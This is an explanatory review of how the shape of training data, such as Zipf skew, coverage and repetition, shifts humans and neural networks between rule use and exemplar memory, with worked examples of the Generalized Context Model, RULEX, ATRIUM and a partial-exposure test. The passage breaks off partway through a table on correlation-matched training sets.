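# How the shape of training data decides whether learners acquire rules or store examples

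## Training distributions, rules and exemplars

Generalization means applying what was learned from examples to new cases. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have argued for decades over how people and artificial neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers) generalize. Much of the argument has been about the learner, such as what the mind can represent or which network designs can learn a grammar. Other researchers keep the task and the kind of learner fixed, change how often each example appears in training, and test the learner on new cases. The training distribution can strongly affect whether learners apply a general rule to those cases or rely on what they remember.

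Suppose a learner that has practised on thousands of subtraction problems has to answer 226 − 68. It may use column subtraction, with borrowing, to get 158. This procedure is a rule because it uses only the features that determine the answer and applies to every case in its domain, seen or unseen. The learner may instead remember that 226 − 68 was 158, or remember that 226 − 67 = 159 and answer with something close. An exemplar is a particular training example that the learner keeps in memory and uses for comparison. The learner may also combine heuristics, which are partial regularities that give the right answer on some range of inputs and no answer or a wrong one elsewhere. If three heuristics indicate that the answer lies between 150 and 180, is below 160 and ends in 8, only 158 satisfies all of them.

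In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text) answer short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68, and found that the models rely mostly on heuristics. For example, one unit inside a network becomes active when the result of a subtraction falls between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. The combined effect of many such units produces the right answer.

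Learners of all these kinds can get every training problem right, but they can differ on a problem they haven't practised, such as 913 − 457. A learner that uses column subtraction answers 456. One that relies on exemplars answers about 455 if its nearest stored problem is 913 − 458. One that relies on heuristics answers correctly if enough of them cover that range of numbers. Otherwise, it is left with several candidate answers and may pick the wrong one.

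Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, point out that the answer to an unseen case depends on the learner's inductive bias, because training data never settle it. Inductive bias is the tendency to prefer one solution over another when both fit the data. The paper treats rule use and exemplar use as two ends of a scale. At the rule end, a decision depends on the fewest features that will separate the categories, and at the exemplar end it depends on similarity across many or all features.

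The frequency of problems might affect whether a learner prefers rules or stored examples. If a handful of problems make up most of the training set, a learner can answer most of it by remembering them. When no problem occurs twice, remembering one helps only if a similar problem appears later.

### Types, tokens and the Zipf formula

A type is a distinct item, and a token is one occurrence of it in the training data. (In language modeling, "token" has a different meaning: the word or piece of a word that a model reads as one unit.) *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* (Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby, 2025) gives the example of the sample "cat, cat, dog, dog, sheep, sheep", which has three types and six tokens. Its distribution is uniform because every type occurs equally often. The sample "cat, cat, cat, cat, dog, sheep" has the same types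 and the same number of tokens, but "cat" accounts for four of the six. A distribution is skewed when a few types account for most of the tokens.

Everyday experience tends to be skewed. A child sees the family dog over and over and many other dogs only now and then (Carvalho, Chen and Yu, 2021, *The distributional properties of exemplars affect category learning and generalization*). The many types that each occur rarely, like those other dogs, form a long tail. Words follow a similar pattern. In a million-word collection of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of all the words and "of" a little over 3.5%, while most of the vocabulary is rare.

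The usual formula for such cases takes its name from the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. Rank the N types from commonest to rarest. The type of rank k then has probability

p(k) = k^(−α) / (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α))

where α, the Zipf exponent, sets the skew. At α = 0 every term equals 1 and the distribution is uniform. At α = 1 the second type occurs half as often as the top one and the tenth type a tenth as often. Natural languages have an exponent of about 1, as Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, note.

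Suppose a training set consists of 1,000 random draws from 100 items. With α = 1, the sum in the formula's denominator is about 5.19, so the top-ranked item has probability 1/5.19, or 19.3%, and appears about 193 times.

| α | Expected count, rank 1 | Rank 10 | Rank 100 | Items expected to appear at all | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.64 bits |
| 1 | 193 | 19 | 2 | 96 | 5.31 bits |
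| 2 | 612 | 6 | 0.06 | 37 | 2.27 bits |

The last column gives the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next draw is. It is the sum of each type's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed: H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k). For 100 equally likely items, this is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Skew lowers entropy because guessing the most frequent item is right more often. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* gives this greater predictability as one reason why skewed input might help a child learn words.

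Entropy is a useful summary, but it combines the number of items with how evenly they are distributed, so a long-tailed distribution can have the same entropy as a uniform distribution over fewer items. The skewed set, for example, has an entropy of 5.31 bits, about the same as a uniform distribution over 40 items.

### Four properties that vary separately

At least four properties of a training set can change how a learner generalizes: the number of types, how even their frequencies are, the share of possible combinations that occur, and how many times each type repeats. Studies often change more than one of these at once.

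The number of types and the evenness of their distribution are the easiest properties to tell apart. Pankratz and colleagues gave people 24 tokens spread evenly over four types, evenly over eight, or unevenly over four. They observe that earlier studies of grammar learning varied either the number of types, using only uniform distributions, or the evenness, holding the number of types constant.

Even that design cannot add types without making each one rarer. With 24 tokens in all, four equally frequent types get six repetitions each, and eight get three. When Chan and colleagues raised the number of image classes in a network's training data from 100 to 1,600, each class likewise became rarer, even though all classes stayed equally frequent and the distribution therefore had no skew.

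Repetition can also change while the number of types and the evenness stay the same. Training for ten times as long on the same 100 items, for example, presents each item ten times as often. In the experiments of *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), the training set contains 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, sampled with α = 1, so the most common string has 100,000 times the probability of the rarest. Because the strings follow no rule, a network that reproduces one must have memorized it, and the researchers can use the spread of counts to relate memorization to repetition.

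Coverage is the share of possible inputs or combinations that occur at least once in training. Suppose the 100 items are ten shapes in ten colours, and a teacher leaves out 20 of the pairings, two for each shape and two for each colour. Coverage would be 80%, but all the shapes would still occur equally often, as would all the colours. A learner that answered correctly on the missing 20 would show systematic generalization, which is success on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training.

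When training examples are drawn at random, a more skewed distribution leaves more items out, as the table shows. In 1,000 draws, a uniform distribution almost certainly produces all 100 items, but a distribution with α = 2 misses about 63 of them. If learners trained on these two sets perform differently, the cause may be coverage rather than skew.

Loose vocabulary has made this confusion worse. *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) reviews work from many fields finding that varied practice slows learning at first but improves generalization later. Different fields have rediscovered this result and given it different names. In those studies, "variability" covers at least four different things, including the number of different examples and the schedule of practice. Raviv said in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary, *The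 role of variability* (2022), that nobody had compared the four directly.

### Skew over items, skills and tasks

The Zipf formula applies to anything countable, so two experiments with the same exponent may have skewed quite different things. Carvalho and colleagues skewed the frequencies of individual items as people learned to sort invented flowers. In the skewed condition, one flower in each category appeared 40 times and the other four appeared 5 times each, while in the uniform condition every flower appeared 12 times. Pankratz and colleagues skewed how often different noun stems appeared with a plural ending, but kept the ending's overall frequency the same in every condition.

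Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, skewed the frequency of whole tasks. Their networks learned 100 different rank orders of the same items, some of them much more frequent than others. Because every order contains the same items, the items in a rare order are not themselves rare.

In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) made some skills more frequent than others in the training data. Their arithmetic problems chain together small operations such as "×3" or "+1", and the frequency of each operation follows the Zipf formula. Chaining magnifies these differences in frequency. With 100 operations and α = 1, the most common operation would be 100 times as frequent as the rarest, and a problem that used the most common one four times would be 100 million times as frequent as one that used the rarest four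 times.

The test distribution is chosen separately from the training distribution, and it affects the score. A learner that has memorized only the ten most common of the 100 items at α = 1, and knows nothing else, scores 56% on a test with the same skew as the training set, because those ten items make up 56% of the tokens. It scores 10% on a uniform test. Wang and colleagues trained on skewed data and tested on uniform data, so a learner could not score well by getting only the common cases right.

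An experiment in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) has a similar mismatch between training and test data. The networks must learn Rule 90, which turns a row of zeros and ones into a new row by setting each cell to 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Some networks trained only on 20-cell rows with 13 to 15 ones, about an eighth of all possible rows. With larger training sets, these networks reached the target accuracy in substantially fewer updates than networks trained on uniformly sampled rows, even though both were tested on uniformly sampled rows.

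### Weights and context

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and large networks have billions of them. Training begins with mostly random weights. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right answer. The training program then works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all of them slightly, and goes on to more examples. Every token in the training data contributes a small adjustment of this kind, so a type with 193 tokens affects the weights far more often than a type with two.

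The transformer is the kind of network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text. Its distinctive part is attention, which calculates how much each element influences the processing of each other element. Attention lets the network retrieve and use information from earlier in its input.

A transformer can therefore answer from two sources, which Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) illustrate with a vocabulary list in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. The training input pairs "oiseau" with "bird", "chien" with "dog" and "chat" with "cat", and ends with "chat" as the question. If the word has appeared many times in training, the network can answer from its weights. This is in-weights learning, in which training stores information in the network's parameters. The network can also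 find "chat" in the list and copy its partner. This is in-context learning, which uses information in the current input without changing the parameters. Both methods give "cat" during training. The network has to use the context when the list and question are in German, which it was never trained on, and its weights when the question is "chat" but the list leaves that word out.

In-context learning corresponds to rules, and in-weights learning to stored examples, only in some tasks. The correspondence holds well enough for the vocabulary list, where the weights have little to hold except the pairs and the procedure for looking them up. But a network that had learned column subtraction would have the rule in its weights. Stored knowledge can also answer questions that nobody has asked before. Russin and colleagues point out that most people have never compared a windmill with a toaster but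 know at once which is larger.

### Skew and memory, skew and rules

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield asked people to choose the digit that went with an image shown in the middle of a ring of seven images and seven digits. The correct digit was always three places clockwise from the matching image in the ring. Participants could learn this rule or memorize a digit for each image. When tested on images they had never seen, people trained on a uniform distribution scored 85.7%, while those trained on a highly skewed one (α = 4) scored 17.0%, not far above guessing. Small transformers showed the same split, switching from the rule to memorization close to α = 1. Earlier, Chan and colleagues had found that strong skew made transformers rely less on the context and more on information stored in their weights, although at α = 1 their networks could use both.

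This evidence suggests that skewed data favours memorisation. However, Pankratz and colleagues describe experiments by Adele Goldberg and others in which children and adults generalised a new grammatical construction better after a skewed sample than after a uniform one. *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* lists similar benefits for picking out words in a stream of speech and for learning new grammatical categories.

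Wang and colleagues report the sharpest contrast. They trained transformers to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement with the same result. The networks failed under uniform training, but with α = 1.5 they learned the task almost perfectly, as measured on a uniform test. That value is well inside the range where Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers had memorized.

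## How exemplar memory and rule search use frequency

Psychologists have built formal models of both kinds of learner, which give a probability for every possible answer and can be used to locate the effect of frequency. In an exemplar model, a frequent item has more influence on the answers to similar items. In a rule-search model, frequency affects which rule the learner settles on and which exceptions it remembers, but the learner then applies the rule in the same way to common and rare items.

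### The Generalized Context Model

The best-known exemplar model is the Generalized Context Model (GCM), which Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s from an earlier model by Medin and Schaffer. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (Nosofsky, 1988) uses a version that accounts for how often each exemplar occurred in training. Researchers have since fitted the GCM to a large language model's word choices.

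The model treats every item as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size or brightness. It first calculates the distance between the new item i and each stored exemplar j:

d(i, j) = w₁|x_i1 − x_j1| + w₂|x_i2 − x_j2| + …

Here x_i1 is the value of item i on the first dimension. The attention weights w add up to 1, and a dimension with a weight of zero has no effect. Adding up differences this way suits features people can easily separate, such as size and angle. For features people see as a whole, such as a colour's brightness and saturation, the model uses straight-line distance.

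Next, the model converts distance into similarity:

s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j))

Identical items have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards zero as distance grows. The sensitivity c sets how fast it falls. The model then multiplies each similarity by N_j, the number of times exemplar j occurred in training, and adds up the results for each category. The probability of choosing category A is A's share of the total:

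P(A) = (sum of N_j · s(i, j) over A) / (the same sum over all categories)

Suppose items differ on only one dimension and c = 1. Category A has exemplars at positions 1 and 2, category B has one at 6, and each category has 10 tokens. A new item appears at 4. It is 2 units from the exemplars at 2 and 6, so its similarity to each is exp(−2), or 0.135. It is 3 units from the exemplar at 1, so that similarity is 0.050. If A's tokens are split evenly between its two exemplars, A's summed similarity is 5 × 0.050 + 5 × 0.135 = 0.93. B's is 10 × 0.135 = 1.35, so P(A) is 0.93 / 2.28, or 0.41.

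P(A) rises to 0.48 if nine of A's ten tokens fall on the item at 2, and drops to 0.30 if nine fall on the item at 1. The point where the two categories are equally likely moves from 3.81 under the even split to 3.97 in the first case and 3.58 in the second. The same amount of skew can therefore widen or narrow a category, depending on whether the frequent item is near the boundary or far from it.

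Other learners respond differently to the same three training sets. One might count each distinct item once, however often it occurred. Another might compare the new item with a prototype, a summary of the category such as its average member. A third might have learned the rule that everything below 4.5 belongs to A.

| P(A) for the new item at 4 | Even split | Nine tokens on item 2 | Nine tokens on item 1 |
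|---|---|---|---|
| GCM, every token counts | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| GCM, each distinct item counts once | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Prototype at the average of the tokens | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Rule: below 4.5 is A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the frequency of items also shifts the average of the tokens, so a resulting shift in the answers does not prove exemplar memory. Unchanged answers do not prove a rule either, since a learner that stores each distinct item once would not shift.

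The size of the effect also depends on c. If c is zero, all items are equally similar and P(A) is 0.5 for all three training sets. At c = 5, the three probabilities are 0.33, 0.47 and 0.10, so the skew has a larger effect than at c = 1.

Attention can remove the effect of skew within a category. Suppose a single yes-or-no feature determines the category and gets all the attention. A new member of A is then at distance 0 from every exemplar of A and distance 1 from every exemplar of B. With 10 tokens in each category and c = 5, P(A) is 0.993, no matter how the tokens are divided among the items. A learner that stores only exemplars can therefore behave almost exactly like one that applies a rule, if it has learned which feature to attend to.

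### Frequent items and their neighbours

Nosofsky tested the model on an experiment that Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth published in 1977. People learned to sort descriptions of imaginary club members by age, education and marital status. Each feature had four values, numbered 1 to 4. A person with more 1s than 2s belonged to Club 1, and a person with more 2s than 1s belonged to Club 2, except that anyone with a 4 belonged to neither. Some descriptions, such as 112, 121 and 211, occurred much more often than others. The description 111, the purest case of a Club 1 member, never occurred in training.

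Afterwards people rated how sure they were of each person's club and of having seen the description before. On a scale from −5 (certainly Club 1) to +5 (certainly Club 2), they were more confident about 111, with an average rating of −2.82, than about the frequent 112, with −2.43. But they were much surer of having seen 112, which averaged 3.27 on the memory scale against 0.49 for 111. Other psychologists had taken this pattern as evidence that people store something abstract in addition to the examples.

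The GCM reproduces both results from stored examples alone. Memory ratings depend on an item's total similarity to everything stored, and 112 has a high total because it matches its own many repetitions. Club ratings depend on how that similarity divides between the clubs. Item 112 is one feature away from 122 and 212, which are frequent members of Club 2, while 111 is two features away from either. With one adjustable number, the model ranked the items in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of .95 for club ratings and .94 for memory ratings. But Nosofsky fitted the model to averages over many people, so individual participants may have been doing different things.

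In another 1988 paper, *Similarity, Frequency, and Category Representations*, he varied frequency himself. People learned to classify colours that differed in brightness and saturation, and one colour appeared about five times as often as the others. They classified that colour and similar colours in its category more accurately, and rated them as more typical of the category. They rated similar colours in the opposite category as less typical. This is the pattern we would expect from the worked example.

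### Ten sightings of one dog

The formula multiplies similarity by the number of tokens, so ten sightings of one dog carry as much weight as single sightings of ten identical dogs. People may not count that way. In *Basing Categorization on Individuals and Events* (1998), Barsalou, Huttenlocher and Lamberts showed experimentally that people track individuals across encounters, build up a representation of each, and use these representations to categorize. Most models of the time, including exemplar models, treated each encounter as a separate unit of learning and could not represent that two encounters involved the same animal.

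Florian (1992), in *Frequency Effects on Categorization and Recognition*, compared three versions of the exemplar model. A "type" version stored each distinct item once, a "token" version stored a new trace at every repetition, and a third left the weight of the repeated item free to vary. She taught 113 students to sort six geometric figures into two categories of three. Some students saw all the figures equally often, and the rest saw one figure three times as often as each of the others. The test included new figures that matched the frequent one on three of four features.

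When students had to answer quickly, tripling the figure's frequency raised the share of similar new figures they put in its category from 63% to 70%. When they could take their time, the share fell from 65% to 60%. The token version predicted a rise from 63% to 72% in both conditions and fitted the answers worse than the type version did. Both versions fitted better when Florian scaled similarity to the frequent figure separately, so that a familiar item could become more distinct from its neighbours. With that change, the token version fitted slightly better than the type version.

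Her students trained until they could complete a whole block without a mistake, so by then extra repetitions may have taught them little more. Still, the results suggest that repetition can add weight to an item but may also teach people to tell it apart from similar items, which reduces its influence on those items.

In some exemplar models, each repetition of an item adds less than the one before. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, tested a network that gradually associates each exemplar with a category, making adjustments whose size depends on the remaining error. If every presentation closes a fifth of the gap between an exemplar's current association and full strength, the association reaches 20% of full strength after one presentation and 87% after nine. Nine times the frequency then gives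 a little over four times the strength. In a model like this, a very frequent item has less influence than it would if influence were proportional to token count, and the tenth sighting of the family dog changes the learner's associations less than the first sighting of another dog.

### Searching for a rule and storing exceptions

By the 1990s exemplar models had been so successful that rules had nearly disappeared from theories of categorization. One reason to bring rules back, according to Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), is that people have a strong impression that they form rules when they learn categories. The two had published a model called RULEX, short for "rule plus exception", with Stephen McKinley in 1994.

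RULEX first looks for a single feature that separates the categories perfectly. If it finds none, it may accept one that is right often enough, or it tries combinations of features. It then handles the remaining errors by storing exceptions, often with only some of their features. When a new item matches a stored exception, the model uses that exception; otherwise it applies the rule. The search is partly random, so two people with the same training can end up with different rules and different exceptions.

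Frequency affects rule search through the feedback the learner gets. A set of 14 nonsense words, used in several of the experiments below, illustrates this. One category consists mostly of variants of "gafuzi" and the other mostly of variants of "wysero". The exceptions are "wysezo", which belongs with the gafuzi words, and "gafezi", which belongs with the wysero words. A rule that uses only one letter can classify at most 12 of the 14 words correctly. For example, a rule based on whether the fifth letter is "z" or "r" fails on "gafuri" and "gafezi".

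If all the words are equally frequent, the fifth-letter rule is right on 86% of trials. If "gafuri" and "gafezi" each appear four times as often as any other word, it is right on only 60%, and a learner that requires 75% accuracy will drop it. If the other twelve words are the ones that appear four times as often, the rule is right on 96% of trials. Repeating a word also gives the learner more chances to store it as an exception. As in the GCM, the effect of skew depends on which items are frequent, but here frequent regular items make the learner more likely to keep a rule, while frequent irregular ones count against the rule or get stored separately. Once the learner has chosen a rule, more tokens of a regular word do not change the answer to a new one.

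### When people already know the rule

An exemplar can influence an answer even when the learner doesn't need it. Allen and Brooks gave the classic demonstration in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991). They taught people an explicit rule for sorting cartoon animals: those with at least two of three listed features were builders, and the rest were diggers. After practicing on a few animals, people classified new ones. They were slower and made more errors on new animals that closely resembled a practice animal from the other category, even though the rule gave the right answer for all of them.

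Thibaut and Gelaes, in *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2006), suspected that two confounding variables had produced the effect. When they controlled for both in their first experiment, the effect disappeared. It returned in a second experiment, in which the new items looked more like the practice items. They also found it in a third experiment using stimuli with spatially separated features, a result that the account of Brooks and his colleagues had not predicted.

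Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, used simpler rules and a stricter test. They gave people a perfectly predictive rule and some examples to illustrate it, then tested them on new items that resembled or differed from those examples only in features irrelevant to the rule, so attending to the resemblance could only hurt performance. Similarity still affected both errors and response times across four experiments, and Hahn and colleagues concluded that people cannot switch it off. If so, answering most new cases correctly does not show that a learner uses only the rule, and items that come up often in practice may keep affecting answers after the learner knows the rule.

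The kind of material also seems to affect whether people use rules or exemplars. According to the review *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, people use rules when the items are easy to confuse, such as lines of slightly different lengths, and exemplars when the items are distinct. Remembering individual lines helps little if people cannot tell them apart.

### Combining the two

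Results like these encouraged models with both kinds of process. Michael Erickson and John Kruschke reported early work on the problem in *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions* (1996) and a full model, ATRIUM, in *Rules and Exemplars in Category Learning* (1998). ATRIUM has one component that learns rules, one that learns from exemplars, and a gate that decides how much weight each of them gets. If the gate gives the rule component a weight of g, the answer is

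P(A) = g · P_rule(A) + (1 − g) · P_exemplar(A)

ATRIUM's gate depends on the item, so training can lead it to favor the exemplar component near a known exception and the rule component elsewhere. ATRIUM can also blend the outputs of the two components, whereas RULEX either finds a matching exception or applies its rule.

Erickson and Kruschke (1998) ran two experiments in which most items followed a simple rule and a few frequent ones were exceptions. The first experiment tested people on items outside the range of the training examples. An exemplar model assigns such an item the category of the closest stored example, even if that example is an exception, but people often still applied the rule. The second experiment varied how often particular items appeared and measured the effect on answers to new ones. To account for the results, Erickson and Kruschke needed a model that combined rules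 with exemplar memory and shifted attention between them.

Frequency can affect ATRIUM in three places, because every training trial adjusts the rule, the exemplar associations and the gate. A frequent exception strengthens its own association and also shifts the gate toward exemplars in that region. Frequent regular items strengthen the rule. This flexibility makes the model realistic but harder to test, because some setting of its parameters may fit a frequency effect in either direction. Exemplar theorists have since built mixed models too. A 2022 paper by Nosofsky and Mingjia Hu explains how people generalize to distant items by a mixture of exemplars and logical rules.

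### Prototypes early, exemplars late

The models so far describe what a learner knows at the end of training. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that this focus on the end of training had misled the field. Experiments had typically analysed only final performance, after many repetitions of about four items per category, and these conditions make the items easiest to memorize.

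The researchers had 32 students sort 14 nonsense words into categories over 392 trials. Half the students learned the categories with exceptions described above, and the other half learned categories without exceptions. Each word appeared once in every block of 14 trials, so the distribution was uniform and each word appeared 28 times. The researchers fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers in successive stretches of 56 trials. The prototype model measures a word's similarity to the prototype by adding up the attention weights of the letters they share. With equal attention to all six letters, a word that shares five of them has a similarity of 0.83.

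Over the first 168 trials, the prototype model fitted better. Its average error was 0.49, against 0.54 for the exemplar model, in the categories with exceptions, and 0.46 against 0.54 in those without. By the end, the two models' errors did not differ significantly. Smith and Minda then repeated the experiment with another 32 students and 560 trials, so that each word appeared 40 times. Over the last 168 trials, the exemplar model fitted much better, with an error of 0.30, against 0.65 for the prototype model, in the categories with exceptions, and 0.20 against 0.43 in those without. The prototype model's early advantage reappeared only in the categories with exceptions. With smaller and less distinct categories, the exemplar model fitted better from the start.

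Simple rules did not explain the early results. In the first experiment, the best one-letter rule had an average error of 1.70 in the categories with exceptions and 1.37 in the others. Even the best two-letter rules did far worse than the prototype model.

Only the number of repetitions changed during training. Smith and Minda interpret this to mean that people begin with a general impression of each category, then memorize individual words as they see them repeatedly. So repetition can favour stored examples even without skew.

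Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that the comparison had put the exemplar model at a disadvantage. In the standard formula, a person for whom category A has 41% of the total similarity chooses A 41% of the time, but people may choose the more similar category more often than this formula predicts. Nosofsky and Zaki raised each category's summed similarity to a power γ before calculating the shares, so the standard formula is the case where γ is 1. In the worked example with an even split, γ = 3 would reduce the probability of choosing A from 0.41 to 0.24, and a very large γ would make the learner choose B every time.

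This affects the dispute because the standard model can produce confident answers only when its sensitivity, c, is high. But a high c makes each training word similar to little except itself, so the model predicts almost equal performance on all of them. People do better on words close to the prototype. With γ, the exemplar model can produce confident answers at a lower c and so reproduce that difference. Nosofsky and Zaki found that the revised model outperformed the prototype model. The early advantage that Smith and Minda reported is therefore weaker evidence for prototypes than it first appeared, although the extra parameter also gives the revised model more freedom to fit the data.

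Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, asked why people rely more on particular items as time goes on, even though memories of those items fade faster than general knowledge. They suspected the uniform schedule of typical experiments, in which a word that last appeared long ago is as likely to come up as any other. Outside the laboratory, the chance of meeting something again falls with the time since the last encounter, roughly as a power of that time. Earlier research had found this pattern in newspaper headlines, parents' speech and email. (The Zipf formula is also a power law, but it relates frequency to rank.) A memory is worth retrieving only if the probability of needing it, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the effort of retrieving it, and on the uniform schedule that probability never drops.

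They gave 60 people the 14 words on a uniform schedule and gave another 60 the words on a schedule where each one appeared often at first and then less and less. Both groups had 616 trials. In the uniform group, accuracy rose from 62% to 73%, and the exemplar model's lead over the prototype model grew, as in the original study. In the other group, accuracy fell from 92% soon after a word's introduction to 81% at the latest stage, and the exemplar model's lead shrank.

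The new schedule changed the spacing of repetitions, but it also introduced the words one at a time, so people had fewer words to tell apart at the beginning. Because the exemplar model's fit depends on how many words a person has seen, Devraj and colleagues reanalysed stretches of trials in which that number was constant. The exemplar model's lead over the prototype model still shrank. The lead also shrank in versions of the exemplar model with γ and with fading memories, and in some versions with γ the prototype model was ahead by the end.

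A second experiment, with 60 people in each of six conditions, varied the number of exceptions. The exemplar model's lead was larger with four exceptions than with two. In both cases, the lead grew over time on the uniform schedule and shrank on the other schedule. With no exceptions, the two models made such similar predictions that their fits followed almost the same course on both schedules.

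## Tests that separate rules from exemplars

Researchers usually test a network by setting some examples aside before training and measuring its accuracy on them afterwards. These held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training set, so they contain the same combinations of features at about the same frequencies. High accuracy means the network will probably do well on more data of the same kind, but it doesn't show how the network reaches its answers.

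Suppose a learner has to sort shapes into "daxes", which are always green, and "feps", which are always purple. The training set contains green diamonds, purple diamonds and purple circles, all slightly different in size. A learner that has found the colour rule gets every held-out shape right. A learner that picks the category whose stored members are more similar overall to the new shape also gets them all right, because every held-out shape nearly matches some stored members of its own category. A green circle might separate the two learners, but neither the training set nor the held-out set contains one.

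### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta and colleagues designed a protocol that tests learners on missing combinations like this one. A learner trains on one of three sets and then classifies a green circle.

| Training set | Green diamonds (dax) | Purple diamonds (fep) | Purple circles (fep) | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 50% | 0 | 50% | either | either |
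| Zero shot | 50% | 50% | 0 | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | 50% | 25% | 25% | dax | either |

In the cue-conflict training set, colour and shape predict the category equally well, so neither kind of learner has reason to prefer one answer. If a learner consistently gives the same answer, it must find one feature easier to learn. The zero-shot training set has no circles, so the green test circle shares only its colour with the daxes and nothing with the feps, and both kinds of learner answer "dax".

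The only circles in the partial-exposure set are purple. The feps come in both shapes, so a rule learner can tell that shape does not matter and still answers "dax". An exemplar learner is undecided, because the green circle matches the green diamonds in colour and the purple circles in shape.

Two scores summarize the results:

feature-level bias = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule score = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

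Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5, for a learner that always follows the irrelevant feature, to 0.5, for one that always follows the relevant feature. An ideal rule learner has an exemplar-versus-rule score of 1 − 1 = 0. An ideal exemplar learner guesses after partial exposure, so its score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The score can reach 1 only if the learner gets every partial-exposure answer wrong, which guessing alone would not produce.

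Real exemplar models need not score exactly 0.5. For example, with equal attention to colour and shape and a sensitivity of c = 5, the GCM assigns a similarity of exp(−2.5), or 0.082, to an item that differs from the green circle in one feature, and exp(−5), or 0.007, to an item that differs in both. Zero-shot accuracy is then 92.4%. Partial-exposure accuracy is 64.9%, because green diamonds make up half the training set and purple circles only a quarter, so the score is 0.275. If the model counts each distinct item once, partial-exposure accuracy falls to 48.0% and the score rises to 0.444.

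The difference becomes extreme if the learner always picks the category with more summed similarity. If it counted every token, it would answer "dax" every time and score 0, just like a rule learner. If it counted each distinct item once, it would answer "fep" every time after partial exposure and score 1. A low score is therefore stronger evidence for a rule if it stays low when the frequency of the green diamonds changes.

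### From points in a plane to photographs

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the protocol on simple learners whose behaviour they could predict. The items were points around four centres in a plane, and only one of the two coordinates determined the category. Linear logistic regression, which adds up the weighted coordinates, scored zero. When they also gave it the product of the two coordinates, the score rose well above zero. The score returned to zero when they added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero.

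Gaussian processes, which here classify a point by its similarity to the training points, scored high. Making similarity fade over a shorter distance, which corresponds to raising c in the GCM, increased their scores further. Neural networks scored in between. A network with 16 units in one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) scored higher than one with two units, but arranging 16 units in four layers made little further difference.

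In the text task, small networks that read one word at a time classified film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews and is equally common in positive and negative ones. The test reviews all contained the word and had the same sentiment. Networks that had never seen the word classified 84% of them correctly, compared with 30.1% for networks that had seen it only in reviews of the opposite sentiment. This gave an exemplar-versus-rule score of 0.54.

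Part of that score probably reflects a preference for the easier feature. Cue-conflict accuracy was only 19.7%, a feature-level bias of −0.3, so the networks found a single word much easier to learn than sentiment. They still used sentiment somewhat, since accuracy was about ten points higher with partial exposure than with cue conflict. All the networks in the analysis had reached at least 80% accuracy on held-out reviews from their own training distribution, so the usual test would not have shown that they could get most reviews of the missing kind wrong.

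The image task used photographs of celebrities and six pairs of attributes, such as "wearing lipstick" and "mouth open". The exemplar-versus-rule score varied widely between pairs and depended on how easy each attribute was to learn, but partial exposure never clearly outperformed zero-shot training. In the analysis across pairs, the estimated score for a pair with no feature-level bias was also positive. Network size made no systematic difference.

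Blond men are rare in this collection, and the networks classified them more accurately when blond women were left out of the training data. A network trained to label people as male or not classified 75% of blond men correctly when its training set had no blond people, but only 60% when the set included blond women. Adding blond women raised coverage from two of the four combinations of sex and hair color to three. A rule that already separated men from women would not have needed to change, so the addition would not have affected a rule learner.

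### Why one correlation is not enough

Partial exposure also introduces a correlation between shape and category, because every circle is a fep. The drop in accuracy might then reflect nothing more than sensitivity to that correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues checked this with other training sets that had the same correlation. If the two categories are equally large, π₀ is the share of feps that are circles and π₁ the share of daxes that are circles, the correlation is

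ρ = (π₀ − π₁) / (2√(β(1 − β)))

where β is the share of circles overall, (π₀ + π₁)/2. Partial exposure has π₀ = 0.5 and π₁ = 0, which gives ρ = 0.58. The values 0.825 and 0.25 give the same correlation. With 400 shapes, the two training sets would look like this:

| Training set | Green diamonds | Green circles | Purple diamonds | Purple circles | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial exposure | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.58 |
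| Same correlation | 150 | 50 | 35 | 165 | 0.58 |

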